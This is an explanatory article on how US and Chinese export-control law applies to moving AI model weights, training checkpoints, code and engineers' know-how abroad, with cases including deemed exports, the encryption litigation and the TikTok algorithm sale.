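# Export controls on AI model weights and technical data as a barrier to training abroad

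## Export controls and what a training run abroad has to carry

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can leave a country or reach particular foreigners. Governments designed them mainly to cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military applications, such as machine tools or encryption software. Since 2020 the United States and China have each extended these laws to parts of artificial intelligence. Their rules matter most because the two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

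A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The calculations gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer may want to continue a run in another country because, for example, electricity or chips are easier to get there or its own government has restricted training at home. It then has to take several things across a border or rebuild them on the other side, and export-control law can require a licence for each.

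### The parts of a training run

The weights are the most valuable part. Together with the code to run them, they are enough to use the model or train it further. Engineers need a checkpoint to resume an unfinished run exactly where it stopped. A checkpoint is a saved state that holds the weights, the training algorithm's working memory and its place in the data. Engineers save checkpoints routinely because hardware fails often in a run on thousands of chips.

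These files are large but not hard to move. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At two bytes each, a common format, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. A full checkpoint typically takes about 14 bytes per weight, or about 39 terabytes for a model this size. A 10-gigabit-per-second line would move that in under nine hours. If a move takes months, the cause is almost certainly the law or the state of the receiving data centre.

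A training run abroad also needs the training code, including the software that divides the work among the chips. Engineers tune this code to a particular cluster and may have to rewrite much of it for another make of chip. Anyone can collect the public web text in the training data again, but filtered mixtures and paid human ratings are slow to reproduce. Much of the rest is know-how about which settings work at scale and what to do when a run goes wrong weeks after it starts. Staff take this knowledge with them when they travel, or share it in calls and documents.

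Chips are the exception, because the developer does not have to bring its own. It needs either a data centre abroad that already has enough chips or a supplier with permission to deliver them.

A developer that cannot take its checkpoint abroad can still restart training from scratch if it has the code, people and chips, though it loses the computing already done. Without chips, it cannot train at all, whatever files it has exported.

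US regulators have identified advanced models by the number of operations, or arithmetic steps, used to train them. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), that was the threshold in the January 2025 US control on closed weights, which are weights their developer has not published.

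The count of operations rises as training goes on, so a run moved abroad midway may be under the threshold when its checkpoint leaves the country and over it two months later. An official can't determine the count from the weights alone and has to rely on the developer's records or estimate it.

### From jurisdiction to licence

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover "items", which include commodities, software and technology, according to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*.

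An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the rules that defines this, covers nearly everything inside the United States and US-origin items wherever they are. It also covers some foreign-made items, such as software into which a foreign company has mixed controlled US software worth more than 25 per cent of the total (10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations). BIS warns that an item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence.

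The next step is to classify the item using BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad field and the letter gives the kind of item. In ECCN 4E091, the former entry for closed model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence. BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Closed weights that are subject to the EAR are therefore now EAR99, unless another entry describes them.

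Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it and where it is going. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the one that comes up most often with AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A licence exception may lift the requirement for certain exporters, customers or uses. If no exception fits, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision.

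A licence requirement can mean some months of paperwork or something close to a ban, depending on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each transaction on its facts. BIS chose this policy for the data-centre control in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to persuade them to approve the application. Approval is legally possible, but a company planning a training run would be unwise to count on it.

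### When a file counts as exported

BIS (2016) revised its definitions of export, reexport, release and transfer in a single rule, and they suit digital files reasonably well. An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner", even without a sale or change of owner. A developer that uploads a checkpoint from Texas to its own machines in Norway has exported it to Norway. If its Norwegian office later sends the file to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, that is a reexport, and US rules still apply even if the file doesn't pass through the United States on the way. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when the Norwegian office hands the file to a local cloud company.

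A conversation can also count as an export. BIS treats technology as "released" when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or through an oral or written exchange. An engineer who explains a controlled technique on a video call to a foreign colleague in Oslo has exported it. If the colleague is in California instead, the law deems the release an export to that colleague's country.

Encryption can exempt storage abroad from export controls, but it hardly helps with training. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. A developer could therefore store an encrypted checkpoint on a Norwegian server without exporting it. To train, however, the chips must work on decrypted weights. Anyone who uses or shares a key to release the contents to someone needs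 the same authorisation as for sending that person the unencrypted file.

### Technology, software and what is already public

The regulations treat software and technology as separate items. Software is a collection of programs, so training code plainly qualifies. Technology is information "necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, according to the definition reproduced in *Technology Definitions* by the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration. The definition's examples include blueprints, formulae and "models", but the word "models" doesn't establish whether AI models are covered. It has been in the definition since at least 1996, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

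Weights do not fit neatly under software or technology, because they are not a program in the ordinary sense and no engineer could read them as instructions for making something. BIS nonetheless classified them as technology in January 2025, though in Mayer Brown's interpretation it left open whether a model as a whole is also technology. The classification matters because showing technology or human-readable source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but handing over compiled object code there does not.

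Staff know-how raises a different difficulty, because controls on technology usually cover only what is "required" for a listed item. BIS limits that word to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. Its example is a product controlled at 400 MHz and above. If three production techniques get a manufacturer only to 399 MHz, and two more take it to 400 or above, only those two are "required". By the same reasoning, a control-list entry for the largest models would leave out most general knowledge of how to train a language model, but might cover a method that matters only at the largest scale. It would be hard to say in advance which parts of a given team's notebooks were controlled.

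Some of what a training run needs is not subject to the EAR. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is outside the rules, so most ordinary training text is probably excluded. The exclusion for published material is more important. Unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once its owner has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and BIS lists posting on a public website as one way to do so. Open weights that anyone may download therefore normally need no licence, even for China. It is less certain that the exclusion covers a model whose terms of use forbid passing it on.

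The exclusion also covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. It no longer applies once a company decides to keep the results proprietary, as leading developers do with most of their training methods. A developer could in principle free a finished model from control by posting it online, but this would irreversibly give the model to every competitor, so it is a poor way to move a commercial training run. BIS has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine tool produce a gun, which can stay subject to the EAR after publication, and a future rule could do the same for weights.

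### Items made abroad and forbidden uses

US export controls can still apply to items made entirely outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Each rule of this type adds a condition about where the item is going or who will use it. For advanced AI chips, any destination in the world meets the condition, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip made in Taiwan with US design software and installed in Malaysia is therefore subject to US rules. Whether it needs a licence depends separately on its destination, user and use.

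End-use and end-user controls depend on what an item will be used for or who will use it. Several of them apply to anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The forbidden uses that BIS lists include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. Under some of these provisions, BIS can also notify a single company that a named item now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department relied partly on the military-intelligence provision when it sent one to the US developer Anthropic in June 2026.

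For a developer in the middle of a move, this power may matter more than the control list, because weights that need no licence can require one later the same day. If such a letter arrives during a transmission, the company must stop until it has the licence.

### China's three classes

China's rules on technology exports, in force since 2002, have a simpler structure and class every technology as prohibited, restricted or free. Prohibited technologies cannot be exported even with a licence, which makes this class stricter than an American presumption of denial. To export a restricted technology, the exporter must get preliminary approval before substantive negotiations with the foreign party, then a licence after the two have signed a contract. The commerce and science ministries list prohibited and restricted technologies in a catalogue. Any technology not listed is free to export, though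 the contract must be registered. "Export" includes transfers through investment and technical cooperation as well as sales, so the rules cover a Chinese developer that sets up a foreign subsidiary and supplies it with restricted know-how. A separate Export Control Law of 2020 governs military and dual-use items.

### Delay and offence

A developer with a half-trained model needs to know how long each of these rules, American or Chinese, would delay a move abroad, and who would commit an offence by moving the model without permission. There may be no delay, or the developer may have to wait for a licence. If a licence is unlikely, the delay may be the time needed to train the model again from the beginning with people and chips already in the destination country. Those committing an offence could include the company, the employee who starts the upload, a foreign subsidiary that passes the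 file on, and perhaps the operator of the data centre that receives it. Because a checkpoint can cross a border overnight, a government may learn of an unlicensed move only after it is complete, in which case the threat of prosecution could have prevented the move only by deterring those people beforehand.

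## Deemed exports, encryption and cloud computing before 2020

No US export rule dealt specifically with AI before 2020, but older rules on technical information covered much of what a developer would need to move, including its engineers' know-how, the source code they share and the files they keep on rented servers. These rules still apply, and BIS built its later AI controls on them.

### How a conversation becomes an export

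The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that defines exports, treats releasing technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States as a "deemed export", even if nothing is sent abroad. Inspecting an item counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. Reading design files on a colleague's screen reveals how to build a server, but walking past a rack of servers normally does not.

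BIS's definition of "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees and those granted asylum. It covers everyone else, including tourists, students and engineers on work visas. The rule stops applying to a Chinese engineer as soon as she receives a green card, even though she is still a Chinese citizen.

For anyone the rule covers, a release counts as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, a release to an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom is an export to the UK, whether it takes place in London, on a visit to Germany or in the United States. By the same reasoning, a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as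 Canadian. The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its own researchers, explains that those rules treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship.

The company needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country would require one and no licence exception applies. The EAR do not regulate hiring, so a company may employ someone before applying for a licence, as long as it keeps the controlled material away from them in the meantime. BIS justifies the rule in its FAQs by arguing that people disclose design know-how most effectively when working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

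That argument probably also explains why the rule covers source code but not object code. Someone who studies source code can learn how the program works. A compiler turns it into object code, which a machine can run but a reader can learn very little from. A company may therefore let a foreign engineer in California run a controlled program in compiled form without a licence, though it would need one to show him the source. The exemption applies only inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

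The deemed-export rule also applies to model weights when BIS classifies them as technology. BIS did so in January 2025, but that control excluded employees.

### What employers certify to get a visa

Since the winter of 2010–11, US employers have had to address the deemed-export rule in many of the visa petitions they file for foreign workers on Form I-129. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the export rules and that it either needs no licence to release its technology to the worker or will withhold the technology until it has one (fact sheet by BIS and the State Department's licensing office, DDTC: *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls*, 2011). The immigration law firm Cyrus D. Mehta & Partners (2011) pointed out that employers sign the form under penalty of perjury.

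The certification applies to the H-1B and H-1B1 visas for skilled workers, the L-1 for transfers within a company and the O-1A for people of extraordinary ability. It does not apply to F-1 students or J-1 visiting scholars, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *USCIS Form I-129 Petition for Non-immigrant Worker*. Those students and scholars are still foreign persons, so a laboratory that takes on a student intern has the same duty, even though no form prompts it to check.

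### An engineer from China at a US laboratory

Suppose a citizen of China, a D:5 country, joins an AI laboratory in California on an H-1B visa. In her first week she sees the laboratory's chip designs, its training code and a published paper.

The chip designs are the hardest case. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending technology for advanced AI chips to China, but it exempted deemed exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) pointed out that companies could therefore show this technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The exemption covers only the controls in section 742.6(a)(6) of the regulations. If the designs are controlled only under that paragraph, the engineer may read them. Other chip technology is on the control list under older national-security entries, and the laboratory would need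 a licence to show her that.

She can normally read the training code without a licence, because unlisted code is EAR99 and a company can generally send EAR99 software to China. That changes if she is on leave from an organisation on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. In a similar case in the FAQs, BIS treats a release to an Indian on sabbatical from a listed organisation as a release to his employer. It requires a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India freely. This doesn't apply to someone who has left a listed organisation for good.

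The published paper needs no licence because it is not subject to the EAR. The same is true of a manuscript that its authors send to journal reviewers or foreign co-authors, intending to make it public if the journal accepts it. But a colleague who explains to the engineer what the paper left out, such as the settings that made a large training run stable, is releasing unpublished technology, which the laboratory has to classify like any other technology.

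If the laboratory moves its training abroad, a similar rule applies there. An office in Norway that shows US-origin technology to a Brazilian employee makes a "deemed reexport" to Brazil. BIS exempts some of these releases. If the office may lawfully receive the technology, it can share it with regular, permanent employees who are nationals only of close US allies (Country Group A:5). For other employees, it must prevent diversion and meet one of several further conditions, such as screening them for substantive contacts with D:5 countries and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. A developer that trains abroad might therefore have to start its control plan by checking the nationalities of its local staff.

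### Licences, foreign talent and enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled about 30,500 licence applications in fiscal 2025 and took an average of 62 days to process each one, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, when, according to that year's report, BIS handled 37,943 applications, approving 85 per cent, denying 2 per cent and returning the rest without a decision. These figures combine deemed exports with shipments of goods as varied as rifles and aircraft parts, so they are only a rough guide to how long a laboratory would wait for permission to brief one engineer.

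A broad deemed-export control on AI would affect a large part of the workforce. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top-tier researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect proxy for birthplace, and some of these people have since become US citizens or permanent residents. Even so, a laboratory that needed a licence for every foreign researcher would probably have to reorganise its teams before it could continue a training run.

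BIS and the other agencies that approved the 2022 exclusion judged that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would unlawfully pass on chip technology. Most respondents to BIS's request for public comment agreed, warning that a licence requirement would hamper recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff. The exclusion was still in place when the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General revisited the subject in *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). By contrast, the department's June 2026 order against Anthropic at first covered the company's own foreign staff.

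The exclusion does not permit anyone to take the technology to China, so an engineer who lawfully learns a controlled chip design in California still needs a licence to explain it to colleagues in Shanghai. But BIS relies partly on companies to track who has access, and its officials told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that they had no programme to check whether the companies' controls work. The same audit sampled 76 of 17,801 approved licences for China and found none that BIS had granted contrary to its rules. BIS's scrutiny therefore looks weaker when a company decides it doesn't need a licence than when it applies for one.

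The best-known prosecution over foreign staff was brought under the arms rules rather than the EAR. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data, and he took some of the material to China in 2006. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the rules applied. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's munitions list.

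A more recent case shows that technical data can leave the country through remote access to a computer. Yuksel Senbol, who ran a front company in Florida, obtained military drawings by posing as an American manufacturer. According to the Justice Department, she let a conspirator in Turkey control her computer remotely so that he could see files restricted to machines in the United States. BIS's 2025 report lists her convictions, which included fraud and violations of both ECRA and the arms export law. She was sentenced to 15 months in prison in October 2024.

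Violations of the EAR that involve a company's own staff more often end in a civil settlement. Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed in 2014 to pay $115,000 in a case that included releases of controlled technology to a Russian employee. Some of the releases took place while its licence application for that employee was pending. A developer would make the same mistake if it let its foreign engineers keep working with controlled technology while it waited for a licence from BIS.

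### The encryption cases

Officials have tried before to stop Americans from sending code abroad, and people who wanted to publish it took them to court. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The department told him that he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

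Bernstein argued that source code is a language in which programmers exchange ideas, so a licence requirement forced them to get the government's permission to speak. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did when someone ran it, regardless of the ideas it expressed. A federal judge in California sided with Bernstein. After the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules at the end of 1996, she ruled against those rules too.

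In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a system that makes people get official approval before they publish. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, and applicants had no prompt route to a court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on published encryption source code. The case later ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

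In a similar dispute with a clearer ending, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but would need a licence to send the same chapter abroad electronically. A district court ruled for the government, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts must also weigh what the code can do, and that national security can justify some regulation. It sent the case back without striking down the new rules.

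The EAR still treat print and electronic form differently. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code on a disk is, unless its publisher meets certain conditions. In 1997, supporters of the encryption program PGP used this difference to export its source code by printing it, carrying the books to Europe and scanning them there. Nobody could do that with a large model, because 2.8 trillion weights, printed at four characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, would fill more than two billion pages.

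The cases are of limited help to a developer. Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish code that people could read, and neither court considered model weights. A company that sends a closed checkpoint to its own servers abroad isn't addressing an audience, which weakens any claim that a licence requirement restrains its speech. The disputes had more effect on policy, because they helped persuade the government to stop requiring a licence for most published encryption code. Anyone who now proposes to control open weights faces the same free-speech objection.

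### Cloud computing and encrypted transfers

Export rules designed around shipments were hard to apply once companies began to rent computing power over the internet. BIS addressed this in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions. In 2009 it concluded that a provider of computing capacity is not an exporter merely because it lets a foreign customer use its machines. If the customer's own files cross a border, the customer is the exporter. In 2011 BIS added that the provider does not need a deemed-export licence for its foreign network administrators merely because they might see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that customers' remote use of software is not an export of that software as long as they do not download it.

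Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that companies across the industry had relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website. By their reasoning, a developer in China could rent advanced chips in a Texas data centre without the chips or any controlled software being exported to it. But a file that a foreign customer creates in the United States is subject to the EAR, so downloading the trained weights to China would be an export, though it would not necessarily need a licence. For an American developer renting servers in Norway, the opinions imply that the developer, not the cloud company, remains responsible for the checkpoint.

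Cloud companies copy data between countries for speed and backup, so a customer could become an exporter without knowing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2016, when it revised the EAR's definitions and added section 734.18, which contains the exemption for encrypted files. To qualify, a developer must keep unclassified material encrypted end to end and not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The encryption must either meet the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or a successor, with key management that follows official guidance, or be at least as effective.

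Encryption counts as "end-to-end" here only if the file stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary in one country to the recipient's in another, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. A cloud service would fail this test if it decrypted files on the way to scan them for viruses, or if it kept a copy of the customer's key. The sender and recipient can be the same company. Data that passes through a D:5 country on the internet does not count as stored there, and a foreign administrator who can access only the encrypted file has not received the data in it.

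The exemption does not cover training, because training needs decrypted weights. Someone who hands over a password or key needs authorisation if they know it will lead to an unauthorised release. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a release is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so an engineer can't escape liability by not asking who will use the key. The rule on keys covers both object code and source code. The State Department's arms rules have a matching exemption for encrypted technical data, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

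A developer could use the exemption to prepare a move. While it waited for a licence, it could store encrypted copies of its weights, code and data next to a foreign data centre, then release the key when the licence came. This would save the time needed to transfer the files but would not shorten the wait for BIS.

### The 2020 control on image-analysis software

In January 2020, BIS placed its first control on a specific kind of AI software, used for analysing geospatial imagery (satellite and aerial pictures and similar data). The entry was very narrow, although many companies had feared a sweeping one for machine learning after Congress told the Commerce Department in ECRA to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

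It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for images, to find objects in geospatial imagery. The software also had to do four things: give users a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house; standardise the scale, colour and rotation of those examples; train the network on them; and use the trained network to identify matching objects in new images. The entry did not cover programs without the graphical interface. On a plain reading, it also did not cover the trained weights by themselves, which a company could have sent abroad without the controlled software.

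For software that qualified, BIS required a licence for export to every destination except Canada, with a narrow exception for some government uses. The deemed-export rule extended this requirement to showing the source code to most foreign engineers in the United States. BIS imposed the control alone but said it would ask the other members of an international export-control arrangement to adopt it.

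The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the software in 0Y521, a temporary series of the control list that it uses while deciding whether an item should have a permanent entry. An entry there lasts a year, and BIS can renew it twice. It renewed this one in 2021 and 2022, extending the control to January 2023. BIS reported that, of the 46 emerging and foundational technologies it had identified by that autumn, it had controlled 45 together with other countries and one alone, and that the unilateral control had expired in January. Mayer Brown suggested in 2026 that BIS could use the same series for advanced AI models once it had settled on technical thresholds.

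## China lists recommendation algorithms, August 2020

On 28 August 2020 China's commerce and science ministries revised their technology catalogue for the first time since 2008. The lawyers Jing, Li and colleagues counted 53 affected items. The ministries deleted nine, changed 21 and added 23 restricted technologies, in fields as varied as drones and aerospace bearings. Most of the attention went to one line under "information processing technology", which restricted the export of "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology*, 2020). TikTok uses this kind of software to choose each user's next video, predicting from past behaviour what that person will watch.

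The catalogue already covered some AI, including machine translation and speech recognition. Along with recommendation, the ministries added speech synthesis, AI "interactive interfaces", software that scores spoken language and software that marks exam papers. They listed all five as restricted rather than prohibited, so a company could still export them with a licence.

The revision seemed timed to affect the sale of TikTok's US business. Earlier that month President Trump had threatened to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold that business, and ByteDance was in talks with American buyers. The day after the revision, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor of trade, as saying that the entries on recommendation and interactive interfaces "may involve" ByteDance's technology. CSET's translator inferred that Beijing was moving towards blocking the sale but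 had left itself room to allow it by quoting an academic rather than an official.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any company (Zhong, 2020, *No bias in tech export curbs*). The denial has some support, because the ministry had asked for comments on a revision in July 2018, long before the dispute. But in March 2023 the ministry said that a sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need a licence under Chinese law.

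### From application to licence

MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009), the measures on exporting listed technologies, have provincial officials decide export applications. An exporter applies to the commerce department of the province or city where it is based, which for ByteDance is Beijing. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter must first pass a secrecy review, for which these measures set no time limit.

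The commerce department has five working days to forward the papers to the science department, which then has 15 working days to have experts examine the technology. The commerce department must decide within 30 working days of receiving the application, though it can send the papers back for correction.

Officials carry out two reviews. In the trade review, they ask whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy, helps the economy and respects the country's international commitments. In the technical review, they ask whether it endangers national security, fits science policy and will stimulate Chinese production of high-technology goods. An application could therefore fail on industrial policy alone, even if nobody thought the technology dangerous.

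If the officials approve, they issue a letter of intent, valid for three years. Until the exporter has this letter, nobody may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party or make a binding promise to export. Read literally, this rule required ByteDance to suspend talks that were well advanced. ByteDance applied to the Beijing commerce bureau for a licence in September 2020. US courts blocked the threatened ban that autumn, and no sale took place.

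Once it has the letter, the exporter has until the letter expires to negotiate and sign a contract. It then submits the contract, a list of the technical documents it will hand over, and proof of both parties' legal status. Officials have 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine and to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect only on the day they issue the licence. If the exporter later wants to change what it is exporting, it has to repeat the procedure.

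The two official stages add up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, almost the same as the 62 days BIS took on average to process a licence application in fiscal 2025. The Chinese figure is a legal maximum, but it excludes the negotiation and any secrecy review, and a missed deadline does not count as approval under the measures. A developer moving a training run to its own subsidiary could negotiate quickly, since it would control both parties to the contract.

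### Exports without a sale

The Chinese State Council's 2001 regulations on technology trade (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*) define exports to include patent licences, transfers of technical secrets, technical services and technology transfers by other methods. The definition has no exemption for companies in the same group, so a Beijing developer needs a licence to give its Singapore subsidiary a listed algorithm, even if the subsidiary pays nothing. The developer most likely also needs a licence if it keeps the algorithm in China but has its Beijing engineers solve the subsidiary's training problems by video call.

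These regulations are narrower than the American ones in one respect. Jing and colleagues point out that the regulations cover only transfers abroad in the course of economic activity, so telling a foreigner in China about a listed technology is not in itself an export. China does have something like the US deemed-export rule for military and dual-use items, because its separate Export Control Law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that supply controlled items to foreign persons. A Chinese laboratory could therefore brief a foreign employee in Beijing on a recommendation algorithm without a licence, unless the government had also classed the algorithm as dual-use.

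The State Council's regulations contain nothing like the US exemption for encrypted files. A developer that stored an encrypted copy of a listed model in Singapore while waiting for a licence would have no rule to cite if it argued that it had not yet transferred any usable technology.

Anyone who exports a restricted technology without a licence can face prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or disclosing state secrets, depending on the facts. If the case is too minor for prosecution, the ministry can issue a warning, confiscate the illegal gains, fine the company one to five times those gains and revoke its right to trade abroad. The maximum fine for exceeding the terms of a licence is three times the gains. Jing and colleagues give the example of smuggling prohibited goods, for which a court can fine the company and sentence the person responsible to up to 15 years in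 prison.

A fine set as a multiple of gains works better against an illegal sale than against an internal transfer. A developer that copies a checkpoint to its own data centre abroad may earn nothing from it, so the fine could be small. The main threats to such a company are prosecution and the loss of its trading rights.

### The narrower catalogue of 2023

In December 2023, the ministries replaced the 2020 list with a complete new catalogue, MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), which took effect on publication. It had 134 items, down from 164, according to a comparison by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (段, 鲁 and colleagues, *因时而变*, 2023). The ministries narrowed most of the AI entries. They dropped the scoring of spoken language and limited speech synthesis, interactive interfaces and exam marking to technology "specially for" Chinese and the country's minority languages.

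The entry on recommendation remains but is now more detailed. It lists learning users' preferences through continuous training on "massive data", sensing those preferences in real time, modelling the content, matching content to users, and the large-scale distributed computing that supports these steps. 段 and colleagues explain that these are successive stages of one recommendation service and that the list is not exhaustive. They conclude that regulators care most about algorithms trained on large amounts of user data, although no rule defines how much data is "massive".

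The new wording makes it easier to argue that the entry covers a trained recommendation model as well as the method for building one, though it mentions neither weights nor source code. Large language models fit the catalogue less well, since a multilingual chatbot is hardly "specially for" Chinese. But the catalogue also restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5, and a strong general model might well reach that. An official could perhaps use this entry to block the export of such a model, but it would be an odd way to regulate a system that does much more than translate. The ministries revised the catalogue again in July 2025, mainly for battery materials and metals, and left the AI entries unchanged.

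### What ByteDance sold and what it licensed

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US operations by 19 January 2025 or face a ban on the app. The law also prohibited "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the American business and its former owner. ByteDance therefore could not help a buyer run the algorithm after a sale, and the Chinese catalogue allowed officials in Beijing to block its transfer to the buyer.

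President Trump extended the deadline five times. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology and the licensing of its intellectual property under Chinese law. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, and a new joint venture took over the US app. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 per cent of the venture, other investors took smaller stakes, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent.

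ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which committed to "retrain, test, and update" it on American users' data. ByteDance's own US subsidiaries continue to run e-commerce, advertising and marketing. These terms come from the venture's announcement, as quoted in Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing on behalf of two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former employee of a ByteDance company. The petitioners want the court to find the deal unlawful because they consider a licence to be cooperation that Congress prohibited.

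The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture is independent of ByteDance. It reasoned that attributing the current code to ByteDance would be inaccurate because the venture is revising the most important part of the software. Its account of the retraining relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, so it is weak evidence of how much the algorithm has changed. The White House has nonetheless lifted its ban on using the app on government devices, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026).

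Beijing approved the deal, but the form of its approval is unclear. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government had signed off. When the deal closed, Trump thanked President Xi for "working with us and, ultimately, approving the Deal". The State Council's definition of an export covers licensing a secret algorithm to an American company as well as selling it, so ByteDance should have needed a technology-export licence. If Beijing's commerce bureau issued one, its terms, including any limits on what the venture may do with a retrained version of the algorithm, are not public.

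The outcome fits the view that the listing gave China a veto over a sale. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm, and the American side had to accept a licence that Congress had apparently tried to exclude. The case does not prove that the listing was decisive, because ByteDance had commercial reasons to keep its most valuable technology and Beijing could have pressured the company without the listing. But the listing gave Chinese officials a legal ground for refusal that they could state in public, and it made any buyer's lawyers treat Chinese consent as a condition of the deal.

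### ByteDance's engineers outside China

The listing gave China a veto over a sale, but not control over where a company does its work. The regulations apply only to technology that leaves China. If ByteDance hires an engineer in California to write a new ranking model there, it exports nothing from China. ByteDance could also keep running and retraining any version of its algorithm that was on American servers before 28 August 2020, because recommendation technology was not yet listed when that version left China.

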